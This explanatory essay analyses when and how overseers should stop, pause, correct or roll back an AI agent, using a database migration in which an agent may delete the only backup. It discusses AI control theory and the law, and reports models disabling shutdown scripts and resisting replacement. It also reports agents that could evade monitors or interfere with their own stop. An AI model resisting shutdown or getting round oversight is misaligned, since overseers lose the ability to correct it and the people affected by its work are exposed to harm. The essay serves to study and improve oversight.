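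Wald's test assumes that a run is either ordinary or deviating from the start. The migration begins normally and may change when disk space runs short. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for a factory process that works well for a while and then goes wrong. It is now known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It adds up the logarithms of Wald's ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

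Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + log[P(xₙ | deviating) / P(xₙ | ordinary)]),

where xₙ is what the monitor sees at step n. The monitor raises the alarm when C reaches a threshold h.

Without the floor at zero, a long clean record would hide a later change. After 100 clean steps, an ordinary running total would be about −25, and the agent would have to make 27 worrying remarks in a row to bring it up to 4.5 (the logarithm of 90), compared with five under Page's floor.

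A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer for a moderate increase in delay. In this example, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 15 steps of delay. If the overseer wants no more than about one false alarm in 100,000 steps, or one in 100 runs of a thousand commands each, the monitor will take roughly 75 steps to detect a change.

A wait of 75 steps may be acceptable for an agent that slowly drifts away from its task, but it is too long to stop a deletion that takes one call. The delay also grows quickly as the sign gets weaker. If the worrying remark appears in 12% of deviating steps instead of 30%, reaching the same threshold takes about 5,500 steps, several times the length of the run. The weak signals that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured within single tasks suggest that real signs may often be closer to 12% than to 30%. Because an agent's steps depend on one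 another, one remark about deletion also makes another more likely, and a monitor that counts them as independent evidence will reach the threshold too soon.

Watching for longer gives the overseer a better estimate of p, but r may fall in the meantime. Rearranging the waiting rule shows how confident she needs to be at each moment. She should stop once p exceeds

B / [B + (1 − r)L].

When the loss is 125 times the benefit, this threshold is about 14% if a late stop would still work 95% of the time. It falls to 1.6% if a late stop would work half the time, and to 0.8% if it would never work. So an overseer should require less evidence before stopping a run as the point of no return gets closer. A monitor with a fixed threshold will tend to stop runs too readily at the start, when there is still time to learn more, or too late near the end.

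### Waiting until the last safe moment

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and robots, often avoid predicting what a machine will do. They ask instead whether it could still recover if it did the worst thing next. A safety filter built on this idea works in four steps:

1. The engineers define the states that count as failure, such as a car hitting a wall.
2. They work backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable, however well the car brakes. In all the remaining states, the car can still stop in time.
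3. While the car is well inside the recoverable states, the driver or the ordinary control program may do anything.
4. At the edge, the filter takes over and brakes.

Engineers call a safety filter "least restrictive" if it leaves every action alone, cautious or reckless, until the last point at which it can still prevent a failure. A car heading for a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, must start braking at least v²/2a from the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second each second, that distance is 25 metres. If the filter takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres in that time, so the filter must activate at 35 metres.

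The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies this idea to software that is too complicated to verify. The complicated program normally runs the machine, while a much simpler program, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A switching module monitors the machine and hands control to the simple program before the machine leaves the region from which that program can recover it. A perfect controller might be able to recover the machine from a larger region, so the switch may come earlier than necessary, but the engineers don't have to trust the complicated program.

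A filter of this kind is a third trigger, besides the early sign and the onset. It stops a run only when the run comes close to an irrecoverable state, whatever the system seems about to do, and it needs no estimate of p. For the migration, an engineer might count a state as recoverable as long as a second copy of the backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent could then plan, begin or even complete a deletion without triggering the filter, because the company could still get its records back.

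It is hard to find the last point at which an overseer can still prevent an unrecoverable state. Engineers can calculate when a car heading toward a wall must brake, because they have an equation for its motion and can measure its speed and distance from the wall. Nobody has such an equation for a language-model agent working on a company's servers, where the relevant state includes the contents of every file, the rules of outside services and what other people have already read. The car also approaches the wall gradually, whereas an agent can go from a harmless state to an unrecoverable one in a single call. If that call deletes a backup, a filter that checks the state only after each action will detect the deletion too late to prevent it.

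As at PocketOS, an overseer may not know when it became too late to prevent the loss, even after the data is gone. Some harms have no listed failure states because the designers did not think of them. Others depend on a combination of steps. Reading a password and sending a message can each be harmless alone, but an agent that reads a password and then sends a message may give the password away.

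Engineers who are unsure of the last point at which intervention will work have to leave a margin. If a car's brakes might work at only half strength, a filter that stops the car before it hits a wall must act 60 metres away instead of 35, and it will take over from many drivers who would have stopped in time. With enough uncertainty, a least-restrictive filter stops nearly as many harmless runs as a monitor that acts on early signs. For language-model agents, the method therefore works best where someone has built in a known deadline for intervening, such as a delete command that takes effect only after 48 hours.

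### If the system can influence the stop

Unlike a car, an AI agent might interfere with its own brakes, and then the point of no return comes earlier. Suppose the migrating agent changes a setting that cuts the overseer off from the server an hour before it deletes the backup. Her last chance to prevent the loss is just before the agent changes the setting, even though the backup stays intact for another hour. The change is itself a deviation, so an onset monitor could respond to it, but only by blocking it before it takes effect.

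If the agent gets round the stop in a share s of the runs that deviate, the probability that a late stop works falls from r to r(1 − s) in the waiting rule. With p = 0.15, r = 0.95 and s = 0.1, the largest harm at which waiting is better falls from 113 to 39. An overseer who has reason to suspect that the agent will get round the stop should therefore stop it much sooner.

Whether an agent would want to interfere is the subject of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The human does know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A human who decides well will allow the action when U is positive and prevent it when U is negative. The robot wants what is best for the human, so it compares three averages:

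- acting at once is worth E[U];
- switching itself off is worth 0;
- letting the human decide is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Letting the human decide is never worth less than acting at once or switching itself off. Suppose the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the robot in the bad case. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. The planner leaves the valley alone for a year for the same reason, but waits for a survey instead of a human's decision.

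The gain comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it is sure that U is +10, acting at once and letting the human decide are both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it also believes that she makes the wrong choice one time in 20, letting her decide is worth only 9.5, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot can be uncertain and still be wrong in a way that makes it ignore the human. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a machine learns what a human wants while working for her. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The human knows which case it is. But in 10% of the games, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, so the system values the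 risky action at +54 when it is really worth −50.

The faulty system still lacks information about which case it is in, but it ranks the risky action higher in both, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. The error and the bad case coincide in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other games, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever she does.

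Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give after the system has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. The faulty system ignores that too. If the programmers instead build the system so that it has to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. She then gets 1 in 90% of the games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. This advantage disappears if the system can reach the risky result without passing the point where she could shut it down.

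One obvious fix is for the programmers to reward the system for shutting down, but then a system that works properly will shut down too, and the human gets nothing. Another is to set the reward equal to what the system would have expected from carrying on, so that it has no reason to prefer shutting down or continuing. In Carey's examples, this works if avoiding shutdown leaves the system worse off, but fails if it leaves the system even slightly better off.

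Carey chose the numbers to make the faulty system harmful, but his objection doesn't depend on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved their result for a robot that reasons correctly about what the human wants, but an overseer most needs to be able to stop a robot when it no longer does. Carey concludes that such theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and he prefers a guarantee that requires only one small, verified part of the system to work. Sha's simple backup program provides a similar guarantee.

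Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doesn't assume that the agent is trying to serve anyone. He asks whether an agent can pursue its goals competently, shut down when somebody presses a button, and never try to prevent or cause the press. He proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, most of which sound harmless. In plain words:

- *An agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to influence it.* If it prefers to keep running, it will choose whatever makes a press less likely. If it prefers to be shut down, it will try to bring the press about. The conditions include thinking at least one step ahead and having no objection to interfering with the button as such.
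- *A useful agent will usually care.* Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank or equate any two outcomes, and its rankings are consistent, it must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of those pairs.
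- *A patient agent will pay to influence the button.* An agent that would rather find 101 facts later than 50 now will, in Thornley's example, give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would cost it the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button could be at most part of a solution. Developers can punish the kinds of interference they think of, such as blocking a person's way to the button, but the agent may learn to avoid only those. It could still use misleading arguments, promises or a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it sees an unusually good opportunity. He is exploring a different approach, in which developers train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, without regarding those runs as equally good.

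These theorems don't establish that the agents companies use today have such preferences. A language model may have no stable ranking of outcomes, and Thornley claims only that the theorems suggest how useful agents will often behave. But some direct evidence comes from *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

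An earlier trigger gives such an agent less time to interfere with the monitor but more reason to. In the replays of the migration, a monitor that acts on any mention of deletion ends 30 runs in 100, while one that waits for the command ends 10. If finishing is worth 1 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0, it would give up to 0.30 to disable the early monitor before the run begins, but only up to 0.10 to disable the late one. Most of that difference comes from false stops. The overseer can avoid this trade-off only by putting the stop where the agent can't reach it. A 48-hour delay on deletions does that, provided that nothing in the agent's account can shorten it.

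## Which forms of intervention leave options open?

A false stop does less harm if the overseer only pauses the migration or holds back a single command. How much less depends on what the agent and the people around it can still do afterwards.

Suppose she acts at t1, when the agent has mentioned deleting the backup and can still finish, ask, delete, or begin and cancel.

| Intervention | What the agent can still do | What happens to users and third parties | What the overseer needs beforehand |
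|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | Anything except complete the held command | The work goes on, unless it depends on that command | A gate the agent can't bypass, and a reviewer who answers |
| Correct by instruction | All four options | The company gets its migration if the agent complies | A channel to the agent, and someone who knows what to tell it |
| Alter the internal state | Its commands all work, but it may be unable to choose some of them | The migration may finish, with side effects that are hard to foresee | Access to the model's internals, and tests of the change |
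| Pause | Nothing until it resumes, then whatever circumstances still allow | The company waits, perhaps with its data half moved | A complete saved state, time to spare, and someone to decide |
| Roll back | What it could do at the earlier point, with less time | Files return to their old state, but sent messages stay sent | Saved states, a record of outside effects, and ways to reverse them |
| End the run | Nothing | The company has to start again or clear up | An orderly way to shut down, and someone to take over |
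| Withdraw the model | Nothing, in this run or any other | Every customer of the model has to switch | Preserved weights, a substitute, and conditions for a return |

Unlike in the earlier comparison of triggers, correction by instruction here doesn't include removing the delete command.

An overseer can also combine these forms. If she doesn't yet know what is wrong, she can start with one that rules out few options. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar set, in which a pause may lead to a modification, and a deferred action may end in a rollback if nobody decides in time.

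### Holding a single command

If a monitor holds the delete command for approval, the agent can keep copying records, explain the command or withdraw it. But if the operator is asleep and the agent can't continue without the disk space, the hold becomes an unintended pause. The overseer should therefore decide in advance how to treat a request that nobody answers. For a deletion, no answer should count as a refusal, and the agent should be free to try something else.

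Reviewers also make mistakes. Perez draws on research showing that people defer to machines even when the machines are wrong, and that they pay less attention when a process rarely needs them. Someone who has to approve all thousand commands in a run will probably approve the deletion along with the rest.

It is better to hold only the few commands that nobody could reverse. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by agents, gives the classical definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. By this definition, copying a record is reversible, but deleting the only backup is irreversible unless the service keeps a recoverable copy, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The definition doesn't cover how long the reversal takes or who has to do it, so the overseer should check both.

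### Why a correction can take more than a pause

A paused agent can do nothing, but if its saved state is complete, it resumes with the same abilities and tendencies as before. In the replays, one in three agents that mentioned deletion went on to delete the backup. An agent paused after mentioning deletion still has that chance of deleting the backup if it resumes in unchanged surroundings, so the pause helps only if the overseer uses the time to act, for instance by copying the backup to another machine.

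An overseer corrects an agent to change what it will do, and the change may outlast the reason for it. Suppose she makes the agent unwilling to touch backups, and an hour later the operator finds that one of them is corrupt and wants it deleted. The corrected agent may refuse, whereas an agent that had only been paused would treat the request as it would have before the pause.

How many options a correction removes depends on how it works. The overseer could write to the system, "That is the only copy. Ask me before you touch it." Or an engineer could alter the model's activations while it runs, adding numbers that make output about deletion less likely. In Frankfurt's thought experiment, Black can intervene in this second way, by hypnotizing Jones or interfering with his brain. If Black had instead offered Jones a good argument, Jones would still have made up his own mind.

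A message and a direct edit both change a system's activations, but we can still distinguish them, just as we distinguish persuasion from brain surgery even though both change the brain. One useful test is whether the agent can respond when the reason for its plan no longer holds. An agent that is keeping the backup because it is the only copy can change its plan if the operator finds a second copy and tells it. An agent with altered activations may not be able to respond to the news until an engineer removes the alteration. An overseer can also manipulate an agent through text. If she falsely tells it that the backup is already gone, she controls it by hiding the fact that matters.

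Altering the activations removes the option to delete the backup only if nothing the agent might ordinarily meet during the task would still lead it to issue the command. The agent has then lost the ability to choose deletion, even though the command still works. If the change only reduces deletions from 10 runs in 100 to 1, the agent still has the option. The change may also remove something useful, such as the agent's readiness to clear temporary files, and the engineer won't know until she tests the altered model on ordinary work.

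Giving reasons is less dependable. When Schlatter and colleagues, whose shutdown experiments Perez discusses, moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, most models became more likely to resist. Perez concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only another consideration for the model to weigh. If the overseer also blocks the deletion from outside the model, the agent can't delete the backup but can still think about everything else as before.

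### When a pause can't be taken back

A pause is fully reversible only if the agent has the same options when it resumes. Saving the agent's state doesn't guarantee this, because many of its options depend on things outside it.

Some options expire during a pause. If the lease on the old server ends at midnight, an agent that pauses at 11 p.m. and resumes at 8 a.m. can no longer finish. Its login token may also have expired. If the agent locked the database before pausing, nobody can book a car while the overseer decides.

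The data also changes during a pause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the overseer pauses the agent at midnight, when it has copied 60,000 of 100,000 records, and that staff and customers change 500 different records an hour on the old server. By 8 a.m., 4,000 records have changed, including about 2,400 that the agent had already copied. If it carries on from record 60,001, those copies will be out of date. The agent needs to check what has changed before it acts on an old plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of ways to control agents, describes one system that makes this check at the last moment and rejects out-of-date proposals.

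Half-finished work can also be worse than none. If an overseer stops an agent halfway through moving a car rental firm's branches from an old booking server to a new one, a customer who booked at one branch may not appear in the records at another. Suppose leaving the migration half-finished is as bad as a finished run is good, whether the overseer stops the agent early or late. With the 15% sign and a late stop that works 95% of the time, waiting is then better for harms up to about 228 times the value of a finished run, rather than 113 times.

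### Stops that do damage

Engineers faced the problem of harmful stops long before AI. Perez's simplest example is the escalator. In Washington's metro, an ordinary stop brings the steps to rest gradually, over as much as 60 inches, so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency button stops them at once and can injure people. The transit authority at first avoided publicising the buttons because it feared pranksters would use them to make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

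A process plant needs an orderly shutdown. A refinery or reactor holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Perez sees the same difficulty with AI agents, which leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions they have already sent. An orderly stop of the migration might go like this:

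1. Block any deletion of the backup.
2. Let the agent finish the table it is copying, but give it no new work.
3. Cancel the jobs it has scheduled, such as switching all branches to the new server at 3 a.m.
4. Make sure that every branch is using the same server.
5. Save the agent's state and logs where it can't change them.
6. End the program.

Only the first step has to happen immediately. If the overseer just kills the program, the 3 a.m. job will still run and switch the branches to a half-filled database.

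British trains have a similar arrangement. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps going while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In the migration, the equivalent safe stopping point is the end of a table.

A system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on the air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions required, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A paused agent may also depend on something that is easy to switch off. If the pause is only a setting in the server's memory, a technician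 who restarts the server may restart the agent too.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Rollback can restore options that the agent has already used up, which a pause can't do. It is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also separates three operations that share the name, which in the migration would be:

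- *internal-state rollback*, such as restoring the agent's notes to what they were before it misread a disk report;
- *workflow rollback*, such as removing half-copied tables from the new server;
- *external-effect rollback*, such as taking back an email that told customers to log in at a new address.

*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's whole memory at every change and lets a user restore an earlier one by asking in ordinary language. The system does not try to undo effects on outside services.

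For workflows, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes logging an agent's actions and undoing them in reverse order if the task can't be completed. The order matters because if the agent created a database, filled it and then connected the branches to it, deleting the database first would leave the branches connected to something that no longer exists. The system works from the log because asking a language model to plan the recovery is expensive and the model may invent things. *POLAR* criticizes several earlier systems of this type because people can audit the rollback only after it has run. An overseer deciding whether to allow an action would rather know beforehand that it can be undone.

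Restoring an old state can cause new damage. Suppose the agent buys extra disk space, and the overseer then restores the agent's state from before the purchase. The agent no longer remembers paying, but the provider still has the money, so the agent may pay again. One study covered by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identified five ways saving and restoring can fail, across five agent frameworks. The study demonstrated double payment, unauthorised forwarding of mail and a way round a malware check. To prevent repeated actions, the overseer needs a record of outside effects that survives the rollback, and the agent's program must check that record before acting.

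Some of an AI system's effects on the outside world are irreversible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes undoing agents' actions much as banks void fraudulent payments, but acknowledges that physical harm by a robot cannot be undone. It also warns that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they can count on a rollback. Reversing an action may also hurt other people, such as a buyer who has already relied on a sale.

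### Is it still the same run?

An exact rollback leaves the agent as likely as before to make the same mistake. In the replays, an agent returned to the moment before the disk shortage would again have a 10% chance of deleting the backup. Some systems therefore let the agent remember what happened. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and adds information from the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback by giving a reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This gives the agent an option it would otherwise lack, and the lesson is a correction by reasons.

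An overseer can usually leave open whether the agent that continues is the same one, which is a hard question in general. If an engineer restores one saved state on two machines, both runs continue the original equally well, and the engineer can complete the migration without choosing between them. The overseer does need to know whether her evidence about the agent still applies. After a plain pause, the old replays still show how the agent behaves, provided that its surroundings are the same. After a rollback with a lesson, or a pause during which the provider replaced the model, the agent may behave differently even if it has the same files and notes.

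Developers can keep a retired model available for later use by saving its weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also mentioned users who value particular models, research on past models and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

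Preserved weights would let Anthropic run an old model again, but they don't contain the state of any customer's unfinished work. Anthropic, not the model, would also decide whether to bring it back. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the policy, calls it a good precedent but says the case that it is directly effective is weaker than it may first seem.

### A model withdrawn and brought back

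When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, it ended a deployment rather than a particular run, but this still interrupted work in progress. According to an Estonian report, am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Anthropic told developers that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new ones would use the customer's default model or Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers could continue with a substitute.

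The model returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but customers did not get back everything they had lost. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers were to have the model in their plans from 9 to 22 June, and the withdrawal covered about ten of those 14 days. After the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

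The service had also changed. A new filter blocked the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it could flag more legitimate coding and debugging requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. A company whose migration stopped on 12 June could have waited for Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 might then have issued some of the migration's commands.

### What the law requires

Under the current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, so a car rental firm's database migration would probably fall outside the rule.

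Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. In the migration, "safe state" could mean only that the agent has stopped. It could also mean that every branch is using the same server and no scheduled job is waiting, which is what the customers need.

Another article requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. This duty can apply before any harm or misconduct has begun.

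Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to make stopping possible, a count that includes laws not yet in force. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly deal with a service or its use. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover a small part of this by requiring a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require preserving model weights and operating data.

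Aviation has a more developed procedure. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, whereas the open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. The order set no return date, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems should likewise state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them.

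He also proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a cloud provider might keep deleted data recoverable. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where delay would be dangerous. Railway chose to offer its 48-hour window, but such a law would require other providers to offer something similar, so an overseer who stopped an agent just after a deletion could still recover the backup.
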